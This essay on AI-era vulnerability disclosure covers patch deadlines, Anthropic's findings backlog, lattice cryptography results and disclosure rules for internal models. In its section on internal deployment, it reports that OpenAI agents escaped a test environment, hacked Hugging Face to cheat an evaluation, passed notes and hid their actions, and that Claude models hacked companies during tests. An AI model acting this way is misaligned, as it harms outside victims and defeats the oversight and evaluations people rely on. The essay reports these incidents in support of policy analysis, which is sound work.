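Publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, so threatening to publish one needs a justification. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) offers one, using a model in which a planner acting for the public decides how long the flaw stays secret and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. Without a deadline for publication, the vendor tends to patch too late, because it pays the full cost of hurrying while its customers bear most of the losses from attacks. A deadline makes delay more expensive for the vendor.

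A simplified example with invented numbers shows why it is best to delay publishing a flaw, but not forever. Suppose a vendor spends $3,600,000/t to have a patch ready on day t, so a faster patch costs more. While the flaw is secret and unpatched, users lose $1,000 a day to attackers who found it themselves. Once it is public, they lose $9,000 a day until it is patched. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses through lost business, and it chooses the patch day that minimizes its own total cost.

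| Policy | Day the patch arrives | Cost of the patch | Losses from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 40 | $90,000 | $360,000 | $450,000 |
| Publish after 60 days | 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Never publish | 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |

Under the 60-day deadline, the vendor delivers on the last day, because waiting another day would save it about $1,000 in work but lose it $2,250 in business.

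AI could shorten or lengthen the best deadline. If attackers find the flaw on their own so often that secret losses rise to $4,000 a day, the best deadline in the example falls to 40 days. A shorter deadline would only expose users, because the vendor would miss it. If losses stay at their original level but the vendor is overloaded and a patch costs four times as much at any given speed, the best deadline rises to 120 days.

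### Where AI strains the routine

Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days works best if attackers are unlikely to find it in that time. If one model can find it, a similar model probably can too, and open-weight models trail by only a few months. VulnCheck, a security firm, expects other researchers using AI to find many of the flaws on Anthropic's list before Anthropic reports them, and worries that attackers will too. Another formal model, *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, treats the release of an update as a disclosure because it also reveals the flaw to hackers. In that model, disclosure can be the best policy only when hackers need few resources to search for zero-days, so AI that reduces the resources needed strengthens the case for disclosure.

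An attacker can also work backwards from the patch to find the flaw, as GLM-5.3 did with Mozilla's fixes. With a strong model, this may take hours, while many users take weeks to install an update.

Anthropic has responded by cutting its deadlines. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps the 90-day limit for flaws reported before 1 January 2027. For flaws reported from that date, the company aims to publish details after 30 days if they are critical or high-severity and 45 days otherwise, or once a patch is out if that is sooner. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, Anthropic aims to publish within seven days, with seven more on request. If a maintainer does not answer within 15 days, it aims to bring in an outside coordinator. It generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing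 full technical details, to give users time to install it.

The shorter deadlines make sense if rediscovery is the main danger. They make less sense if maintainers cannot keep up, and the latest counts suggest that many can't. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models had produced | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms had reviewed | 6,376 |
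| Findings that those firms had confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Findings that maintainers had received | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers had acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers had patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |

About 12% of the reported flaws had a patch. The share may rise, since patches take time to write, but it does not show how many users have installed the patches. Some of the reports may also be wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without the outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

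Human review is the main limit on how many flaws Anthropic reports. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partner firms have confirmed many flaws that they have not yet reported, because they lack the capacity. The list of candidates has grown by nearly 15,000 since VulnCheck wrote about the backlog, when it stood at 23,019. Companies' security response teams and open-source maintainers told VulnCheck that they had more reports than they could handle. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) acknowledges that maintainers are receiving more reports, and says its staff take this into account when deciding whom to contact.

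Anthropic's policy is to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many findings. This is considerate, but the deadline protects users only after the maintainer has received a report, so a flaw that hasn't been reported has no deadline. A company could meet every 30-day target while leaving serious flaws unreported for six months. Its list of unreported flaws would also be very useful to anyone who stole it.

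Outsiders can check part of that list without seeing it. Anthropic publishes a ledger containing a hash of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a fixed-length string that anyone can compute from a document, but nobody can feasibly work out the document from the hash. When Anthropic later publishes the details of a finding, readers can compute the hash and confirm that it matches the one in the ledger. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries. Each has a commitment date, so readers can see how long a finding has waited, although these dates come from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day the hash appeared. Readers cannot use the ledger to find out about flaws that Anthropic never entered.

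A developer's contracts can also hinder reporting. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic required Glasswing partners to keep their findings inside the programme until May 2026, when it began allowing them to tell maintainers, regulators and others, as long as they followed responsible-disclosure standards.

### Whether a report without a fix is enough

A large software company with a paid security team can usually write a better patch than an outsider, and a clear report may be all it needs. But for a volunteer who maintains a program alone, each report means unpaid work, and under a fixed deadline the flaw's details may become public even if the volunteer hasn't had time to fix it.

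The argument from rescue supports doing more here. A developer whose model has found and analysed a flaw can often have the model draft a patch with little extra effort. The developer also bears some responsibility for the volunteer's workload, because it chose to search the program and set the deadline.

But a proposed fix doesn't always help. A bad patch can add a new flaw, and checking it can take longer than writing a good one. Outsiders may not have the source code of a commercial program. Anthropic's disclosure policy addresses some of these problems. When the company has the source code and its tools produce a possible patch, it includes the patch, labels its origin and offers to help the maintainer finish it. In June, Anthropic called checking, disclosing and patching flaws the new bottleneck and promised to shift its support towards that work.

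A developer that reports a flaw without a fix has met its duty to warn, but not its duty to help if it knows that the maintainer cannot act on the report and it could easily provide a tested patch, an engineer's time or money. An unread report does not protect the program's users, who are the people at risk. A developer with no help to offer should at least send the most serious findings first.

### Four papers on lattice cryptography

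Some flaws have no single maintainer who can fix them. Public-key cryptography, for example, lets computers agree on a secret key or verify a signature without first sharing a secret. It relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a practical amount of time. A weakness in the mathematics affects every program that uses it, and replacing the affected cryptography everywhere can take years.

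A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of the public-key cryptography now in use, so NIST, the US standards agency, has chosen replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest a given position is extremely hard in so many dimensions. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make the systems more efficient but may give attackers something to exploit.

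Anthropic had already published attacks found by a model it was withholding. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) describes the two attacks the company released in July, one of them against HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. According to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026), the model worked largely alone for about 60 hours. For the smallest test version of HAWK, it cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme. NIST was still evaluating HAWK, so publication stopped a weak system from becoming a standard and exposed few people, if any.

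On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that an internal Claude model had found. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported that the company had sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier. Three of the papers support the security of unstructured lattices, which lack the repeating patterns of structured ones. The fourth describes a new quantum attack on certain structured-lattice problems. The proofs came in a form that the program Lean can check step by step, so nobody has to trust Anthropic or Claude that the theorems are correct.

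A correct theorem does not tell a bank whether its data is safe. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, addressed that question on the day of publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time, leaving out less important factors, as

n^(poly(k) · log n)

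where n is the size of each structured component, k is the number of components, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If k stays fixed, this grows much more slowly than an exponential as n increases. Suppose one attack takes 2^n steps and another takes n^(log₂ n). Doubling n from 256 to 512 multiplies the work of the first by 2^256 and the work of the second by only 2^17.

The NIST standards, however, gain security by increasing k while keeping n at 256. At the sizes people use, the new attack is far slower than older ones, which are already far too slow to be practical. CIRG calculated that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions.

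CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, though it does not know whether the attack will ever threaten real systems. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It also advised organisations to use the highest security level they can support, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and design systems so that they can replace a scheme quickly. It asked AI developers to share which systems resisted their models and how hard they had tried to break them. This would be valuable because a serious attack that fails is evidence of security that only the developer would otherwise have.

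Officials reached similar conclusions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to keep to their existing timetables, according to *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026). In its 3 December *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*, NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

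### The discoveries that stayed secret

A much vaguer warning about cryptography that people already use came the same week. The public had first heard of possible breakthroughs through rumours. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes cryptic social media posts by company employees and claims from researchers who said they had seen the findings.

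On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Yet the NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026), the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice, and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two descriptions.

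The next day, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, corrected many people's assumption that the warning was about the lattice papers. He described the discovery as new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice results (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms, but said he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

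On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They would not reveal their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries. They also said that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

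Neither the companies nor the US government said whether the discoveries weakened the affected systems or broke them. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes the resulting speculation, including fears that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within weeks.

| | HAWK, July | Lattice papers, November | Unpublished discoveries, December |
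|---|---|---|---|
| What they affect | A proposed standard | Standards that organisations are now adopting | Some cryptography now in use |
| What the public learned | The attack and its cost | The full papers and proofs | That mathematical weaknesses exist |
| Who could check | Any expert | Any expert | The companies and the governments they or their allies informed |
| What people could do | Withdraw the scheme | Test the attack, choose stronger settings, combine schemes | Move to post-quantum cryptography sooner |

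The companies' own plans may be the most informative part of their statement. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to spend several years replacing their cryptography, but now aim to finish by the first half of 2027. Britain's deadline for the highest-priority systems is still the end of 2030. The companies may be moving faster only because they are rich and attractive targets, or they may know something that would lead a hospital to hurry too. The hospital cannot tell which.

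### When secrecy is justified

Secrecy has a better case here than it does for an ordinary software flaw:

1. Naming a weak algorithm tells attackers where to look, and confirmation that a weakness exists makes the search more worthwhile.
2. Defenders need years to replace an algorithm, so a 90-day deadline would expire long before they finished.
3. Most defenders should move to post-quantum cryptography whichever algorithm is weak, so further details would do little for them.
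4. The developer should therefore keep the details secret until defenders have had time to move.

The weakest point is the claim that details would add little. An organisation that can replace only some of its systems next year needs to know whether to start with those that encrypt data or those that sign software. The NSA has also warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data to read later. Anyone who has sent encrypted data needs to know whether it is at risk, because changing the encryption now won't protect copies already taken.

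The warning also revealed some of what secrecy was meant to protect. Attackers know that at least two teams found something, and the companies point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". If a foreign developer's model finds the same weakness, continued silence will mainly keep defenders from learning about it. Still, knowing that an attack exists is very different from having it, and the companies may have judged that difference correctly.

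A developer should be able to make exceptions to disclosure, but it needs rules for them. Otherwise it could withhold any finding that is embarrassing or commercially useful. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure and a procedure for judging information hazards, so that researchers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Three requirements would make an exception much easier to trust.

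Before deciding how much to disclose about a flaw, the developer should write a threat model that describes who could exploit the flaw, what they would need, and what each further detail would give them. It should answer the same questions about defenders. Writing this down first makes it harder to invent reasons for the decision later.

Someone outside the company should then review the reasons, with access to the finding itself. CIRG shows that a qualified panel can assess results before publication, although a panel reviewing a secret attack would need strict security and few members.

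The exception also needs regular review, perhaps every 90 days for cryptography, or sooner if someone else publishes a related result. The developer would not have to publish anything at these reviews, but it would have to renew the decision and give reasons. It could publish a hash of the finding immediately, as Anthropic does for software flaws, so that outsiders could later check what it knew at the time.

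By this standard, the December disclosure was only partly adequate. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses, restricted access to them and told people what to do. But their joint statement contained no threat model, no named independent reviewer and no date for reconsidering the secrecy.

### Flaws that governments keep

If a developer reports a flaw only to a government, the people at risk may never hear of it, because governments sometimes keep flaws secret for spying, policing or military operations. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret and built an exploit for it called EternalBlue, which leaked in April 2017. A month later, attackers used EternalBlue in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

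The US government uses its Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose such flaws. Under rules the White House published in November 2017, representatives of several agencies weigh the danger to the product's users against the flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement. The rules favour disclosure unless there is an overriding reason against it, and require a yearly review of the flaws the government withholds. But the NSA runs the process's secretariat, most decisions are secret, and agreements with outside partners can restrict what the government discloses.

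There is no public evidence that the US government is exploiting the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found. It has urged people to stop using vulnerable cryptography, and doing so would make the weaknesses less useful for spying. But the NSA both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, so it may benefit if other countries are slow to switch. A developer should therefore not treat the NSA's agreement as the independent review that an exception needs. It should also avoid any deal that would stop it from warning the people at risk if the government delayed too long.

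## Telling the public about models kept inside the company

Anthropic has not released the Claude model that found the results in the lattice papers, and the papers gave readers very little information about it. Developers often use a model for months before outsiders see it. OpenAI staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release, according to Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

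A developer owes the public some information about a model even before releasing it, because an unreleased model can harm people who have never used it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) contrasts AI with products such as cars and toys, which companies test before sale because the main danger is to the customer.

### How an unreleased model affects outsiders

Developers use their best models to write code, run experiments and help train later models. A model that did this work badly, or that someone had tampered with, could leave security holes in products that millions of people use. Thieves can also steal a model that its developer has not released.

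Using a model internally also gives its developer an advantage over everyone else. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as saying that the model Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. He said it had let his team bring some plans forward by six months.

The most serious known incident is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) recounts that OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an internal evaluation. The agents had been passing notes to one another for months, and they also broke into a second company. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026)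 quotes OpenAI's technical report as saying that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests run without the monitoring it uses on public versions.

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that developers' published tests may not reflect how they use their models. If a developer tests a model with its safeguards on and then lets staff use it without them, the published results describe a safer setup than the one staff use.

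Sources told Mills for Axios' 24 November report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their best models. They said internal models had become difficult or impossible to control in some tests, and that people at both companies were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. Worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter, so we can't tell from the article how common this view is. But these sources know the models far better than outsiders do.

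Anthropic's spokesperson warned that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The spokesperson said the company's responsibility "starts in training and covers how we use models ourselves", and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's position is hard to reconcile with the idea that a developer's duties begin at release. The reasoning in *Johnson* also counts against that idea. Under that reasoning, whoever creates a hidden danger owes a warning, and outsiders cannot test an unreleased model or see how staff use it.

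What a developer should disclose about a powerful model it keeps inside the company depends on who can use the information. The court in *Thompson* would have asked what anyone could do with a warning that such a model exists. A householder who hears that OpenAI has one in its data centre can do little, but a regulator can inspect the data centre, and a company like Hugging Face can look for intruders if it knows what to look for.

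### Five things a developer could disclose

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose disclosures in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Their proposal covers any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can also use it. They generally favour a short public summary, with details given privately to regulators and auditors.

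The table divides the information slightly differently, because a model's existence, the evidence about it and its accidents each raise separate problems.

| What to disclose | Who should hear | What publication could cost |
|---|---|---|
| That the model exists | Governments at once, everyone after a short delay | Rivals learn the developer's plans |
| What it can do | Everyone in outline, governments and affected defenders in detail | Rivals speed up, and attackers learn what is possible |
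| The evidence for this | Auditors in full, everyone in totals | Attackers or the model itself could learn how to get past safeguards |
| How the company uses it | Governments and auditors in detail, everyone in outline | Rivals copy working methods or automate faster |
| What has gone wrong | Victims at once, governments within days, everyone once it is safe | Attackers learn methods, and the company may stop looking for problems |

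People cannot ask questions about a model they have never heard of. When news of Mythos Preview leaked in March, shares in several security companies fell, so anyone who had known earlier could have profited. Telling everyone at once is fairer than letting the news leak. Charnock and colleagues worry that details of how a model relates to the developer's other models could reveal a new training run to competitors, and they suggest telling regulators and auditors first and the public a little later.

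The most useful public fact about capabilities may be how far the internal model exceeds the ones people can already use. A hospital's security staff could plan for a large jump in hacking ability without knowing how the model achieves it. Charnock and colleagues also want scores on a few tests of AI research and programming, updated at least every 90 days. High scores might lead rivals to work faster, which is a real drawback, but Anthropic has already published much of this information for Mythos Preview, including an average fourfold productivity gain reported by its staff.

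Auditors need to try the model, read raw results and attack the safeguards themselves, not just read the developer's summary. David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Publishing these weaknesses before Anthropic had fixed them would have helped thieves and possibly the agents. Charnock and colleagues distinguish this sort of detail from general information about how a developer trains a model to behave well, which is much safer to publish.

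Proposed disclosures about internal use include what tasks the models do, whether they work for seconds or days without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The last figure would be very useful to outsiders. If people review 95% of such changes, a misbehaving model has few chances to influence its successor unnoticed. If they review only 5%, it has many, although a hurried review may not catch much. A company that publishes a low figure will face criticism, and a rival that sees it may feel pressure to cut its own reviews.

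After an incident, the developer should tell the victim first. When Hugging Face investigated an attack by an unknown AI agent, its staff could have worked faster if they had known whose agent it was and what its goal was. But a developer can only report what it notices, so this duty does little without good monitoring. Charnock and colleagues quote concerns that compulsory publication would discourage developers from examining their own practices closely. Confidential reports reduce this problem, and so would penalties for failing to examine those practices.

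According to the same paper, a developer that can't manage all of this should prioritise four of the proposed disclosures: how far its internal models exceed its public ones, what safeguards the internal models have, which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, and how much of the training process humans review.

Developers usually describe a model in a system card, a document they publish at release, so a model that is never released may never get one. Charnock and colleagues recommend a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly.

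They admit that outsiders will find such reports hard to verify, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record can be used against them later. This seems optimistic, since a company about to raise money could benefit from a false impression long before anyone disproves it. Outside access is a better safeguard, and it has a precedent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks.

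### Mythos Preview's missing false alarms

Anthropic disclosed far more about Mythos Preview than developers usually do about a model they are withholding, but it left out some of the most useful numbers. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on the blog Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie compared the announcement to a highlight reel. Anthropic told the public about the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and the 181 working Firefox exploits, but not about how often the model reported flaws that were not there.

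Anthropic said that outside contractors reviewed 198 of the model's findings and agreed with its severity rating 89% of the time. This shows that the model was good at judging severity, but it isn't a false-alarm rate for everything the model flagged. Suppose one model raises 220 alarms and another raises 20,000, and each company picks out 198 good ones for review. The reviewers would report the same agreement for both. The first model could almost work alone, whereas the second would need a team of experts to discard about 100 bad alarms for every good one. Schneier and Lie mention research on similar models which found that those that caught nearly every real bug also reported plausible but nonexistent ones in code that programmers had already fixed.

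Anthropic published a 244-page model card, and the UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of the model. The institute's network simulations partly answer the objection about false alarms, because a model that mostly produced them could hardly have completed a 32-step attack. The institute also reported that the model failed on industrial control systems, which an advertisement would have left out. But a software maintainer still can't learn from the model card or the tests how many of the model's bug reports will waste her time.

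Anthropic's later figures are more informative. Outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they had reviewed by 2 November, but these findings came from several Claude models, and the firms had not reviewed the other 31,590 on Anthropic's list. The share of real findings on the full list could therefore be anywhere from 16%, if all the unreviewed ones are wrong, to 99%, if they are all right. Anthropic could narrow this range by having experts check a random sample of the unreviewed findings. A sample of 200 would be enough to estimate the share of these that are real to within about seven percentage points, and Anthropic could publish the result without describing any of the flaws.

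Schneier and Lie want independent audits and compulsory disclosure of this kind of overall performance figure. They object that Anthropic, a private company, is deciding which critical systems to protect first while the public has little evidence to judge its choices by. They do not accuse it of bad faith, and they regard its decision to withhold the model as a sign of seriousness.

### Whether claims of danger are advertising

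One reader of the essay called the claim that Mythos was too dangerous to release "pure marketing hype" and compared it to what OpenAI had said about GPT-2. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that warns that its model can break into any operating system is also telling customers how capable the model is. Few people can show that the warning is exaggerated while the company withholds the model.

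A commercial motive does not make a warning false, however, because a company might describe a danger truthfully and also welcome the publicity. A warning is more credible when it comes with evidence that a company with a mediocre model would struggle to produce.

Suppose you think it equally likely that a model is dangerous and that its maker is exaggerating. A dramatic announcement should not change your mind, since you would expect one either way. Now suppose an independent laboratory gives the model a test that a dangerous model would pass 80% of the time and an ordinary one 5%. If the model passes, the odds become 16 to 1 that it is dangerous, a probability of about 94%. These numbers are invented, but they show why one hard test by outsiders can be stronger evidence than hundreds of pages from the developer.

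The outsiders should choose the tasks and be free to publish failures. They should also run cheaper public models on the same tasks, because a withheld model adds little danger if public ones perform just as well. Schneier and Lie report that the security firm Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. This weakens the claim that Mythos Preview was unique, but perhaps not by much, since a flaw is easier to find once someone has announced which program contains it. A fairer comparison would test the withheld and public models on code that nobody has searched yet.

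Giving up sales is also evidence that a company's warnings are more than advertising. Anthropic chose not to sell Mythos Preview widely in April, although it charged participants high prices and may have gained in reputation. Unflattering disclosures are harder to explain as advertising, because a company that only wanted attention would have little reason to announce that its models had hacked three companies while it wasn't properly watching them.

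### What the law requires

California and New York have laws that specifically mention internal use of AI models, and Illinois has also passed a law on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's older AI Act is less clear about internal use. As of December 2026, these laws mostly require developers to tell governments, rather than the public, about internal models.

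| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Must the developer publish a report on a model it uses only internally? | No | No | No clear requirement |
| Must it report internal risks to the government? | Yes, normally every three months | Yes, quarterly | Yes, if the Act covers the model |
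| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and protect unreleased models from theft. The framework describes the company's general approach, so it need not mention any particular model.

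A developer must also publish a report on each new model it deploys. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners so that they could find flaws in their own software, which looks like deployment. It therefore probably had to publish a report in April, though one much shorter than 244 pages would have been enough. It did not have to publish one for the model behind the lattice papers if only its own staff used that model. The duty to report depends on whether third parties can use a model, regardless of how dangerous it is.

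California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the risks from internal use but must keep them confidential. Incident reports are also exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual report with anonymous, combined information about incidents, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

The law defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it causes death, injury or a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in probably meets none of these tests. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Sam Manning, Chan's colleague at GovAI, said that the agents had tried to hide what they had done, so OpenAI might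 have had to report the incident on this ground. Whether a victim learns who attacked it should not depend on such a fine legal distinction.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This rule covers statements about internal models, and it appears to apply whether they exaggerate the risk or understate it. A company that invented a catastrophic danger to impress customers could be breaking the law. The law also protects employees from retaliation if they report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. It doesn't list journalists, so the people who spoke to Mills may have taken a considerable risk.

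New York's law is similar. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that developers' frameworks must cover internal use, but that only deployment triggers a public report on a particular model. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, says incident reports must state whether internal use was involved. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) found that these reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public won't be able to request them.

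Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers internal models. The Act applies to general-purpose models that a company places on the EU market. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's examples of this include using a model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The law firm Weil concludes in *Are you a GPAI model provider?* that models outside those two cases are generally exempt. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the Act more broadly. It argues that developers build internal models into larger systems with tools and permissions, and that a model in such a system counts as being on the market.

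Pistillo also thinks the Act could cover internal use, partly because it applies to AI systems that a company supplies "for own use in the Union". But the Act exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. It probably covers a model that helps run a chatbot in Europe, but probably not one that only proves theorems in California. Whether it covers a model that trains its own successors is less clear, which is a problem because this may be the most dangerous internal use.

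If the Act does cover a model, companies that have signed its voluntary code of practice must tell the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, how they have used the model, including to develop or test other models. The office can also demand access. In May, the Commission still had no access to Mythos, and its spokesman said it would ensure access, if needed, once the office's powers began in August (LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Mythos already had outside users, but the developer of a model that has never left the company's American offices could first dispute whether the Act applies.

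### Using only released models for research

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes a much simpler rule: developers should use only publicly released models for their own research and development. He proposed it the day Mills's article appeared. He argues that the gap between internal and public models hides progress from the public and needlessly intensifies the race between companies. He estimates that between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models led its public ones by an average of about five points on an index of AI capability.

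Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, makes a more detailed version of the proposal. Dario Amodei had suggested a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a developer could use a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel would require the model to be publicly available for at least 90 days first. His argument has three steps:

1. Using a model to build its successor is more dangerous than releasing it to the public.
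2. The problems that a developer must solve before releasing a model are among those it must solve before trusting the model to build its successor.
3. A model that is too dangerous for the public is therefore too dangerous for AI research.

AdamYedidia (2026) writes in *Dwarkesh on public model release* that a developer should take the smaller risk before the larger one.

The second step is doubtful. A perfectly obedient model would be dangerous if released to the public, because it would obey criminals, but much less dangerous if only a few trustworthy researchers could use it. The developer would need strong defences against hostile users before releasing it, but could do without most of them in the laboratory. Patel replies that monitors which cannot catch a model helping to make a bioweapon cannot be trusted to catch a group of agents sabotaging the next model. This is a good answer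 when the monitors are at fault or the model itself is unreliable, which is what Mills's sources seem to fear, but a poor one when the only problem is malicious customers.

Patel wants developers to protect the models they release. They could add safeguards and even make the public version refuse to do advanced AI research. He would let Anthropic use Mythos for its own research if Fable, the safeguarded version, was already public. Allowing these restrictions makes the rule safer, but it also means the public tests a different version from the one staff use. Customers could spend 90 days with Fable and learn little about how Mythos behaves when it runs experiments for a week without safeguards, so Chan's complaint about unrepresentative tests would still apply.

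The rule would probably slow developers down considerably. Brinton's figures include an early version of Mythos Preview that most Anthropic staff could use in late February. If Fable 5, released on 9 June, counted as its public version, Patel's 90 days would have ended on 7 September, even if the days Fable was offline counted towards the total. Anthropic would have waited more than six months to use Mythos Preview to build a successor. People who want slower progress will see this as a benefit. But a developer that wanted the 90 days to start sooner would have a strong reason to release a model before its safeguards were ready, and rivals in countries without the rule could carry on as before.

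Read strictly, Brinton's version would also stop developers from using an unreleased model in safety research, including research on making that model safe to release. Any workable rule needs an exception for testing. Someone with access to the company's records would then have to check that staff were not using the exception to do ordinary research.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) makes another proposal, which avoids the pressure to release. A developer would file a hash of each new model with an auditor, and staff could use that version only for safety testing until a fixed period has passed. The period would be 10 days at first and might later rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could permit earlier use of a particular version, for instance to counter a model already doing damage.

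Filing a hash and observing a waiting period would give testers time but would not inform the public. Brinton and Patel are right that people outside the company should know what kind of model is being used to build the next one, but a developer can tell them without releasing it. It could publish a summary of the model's abilities and safeguards when it files the hash, and give the auditor access during the waiting period. If the tests went badly, the developer would neither use the model in its research nor release it. The public would have to trust the auditor and would lose the discoveries that millions of users make by accident, but it could learn that the model exists without a dangerous release.

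## The claims of defenders who are not given the model

When a developer publishes a good account of a withheld model, a hospital learns what it may have to face, but it still can't use the model to look for its own weak points. European banks and officials asked for that kind of use in the spring of 2026, and they waited months for a partial answer. Their case, and that of any other excluded defender, runs roughly as follows:

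1. The developer's work raises the threat I face.
2. Access to the model would materially protect me.
3. Admitting me would add little risk for anyone else.
4. The developer therefore owes me access, or something as good.

The argument needs a principle to connect its premises to its conclusion, and Hansson's rule about risk is one. Under this rule, a developer may expose people to risk only within an equitable system that works to their advantage, so it can hardly refuse them a protection it can easily provide. A developer that rejects the rule might still owe defenders help because it has a duty to rescue or because they depend on it, but those grounds support giving them access to the model only when lesser help would fail.

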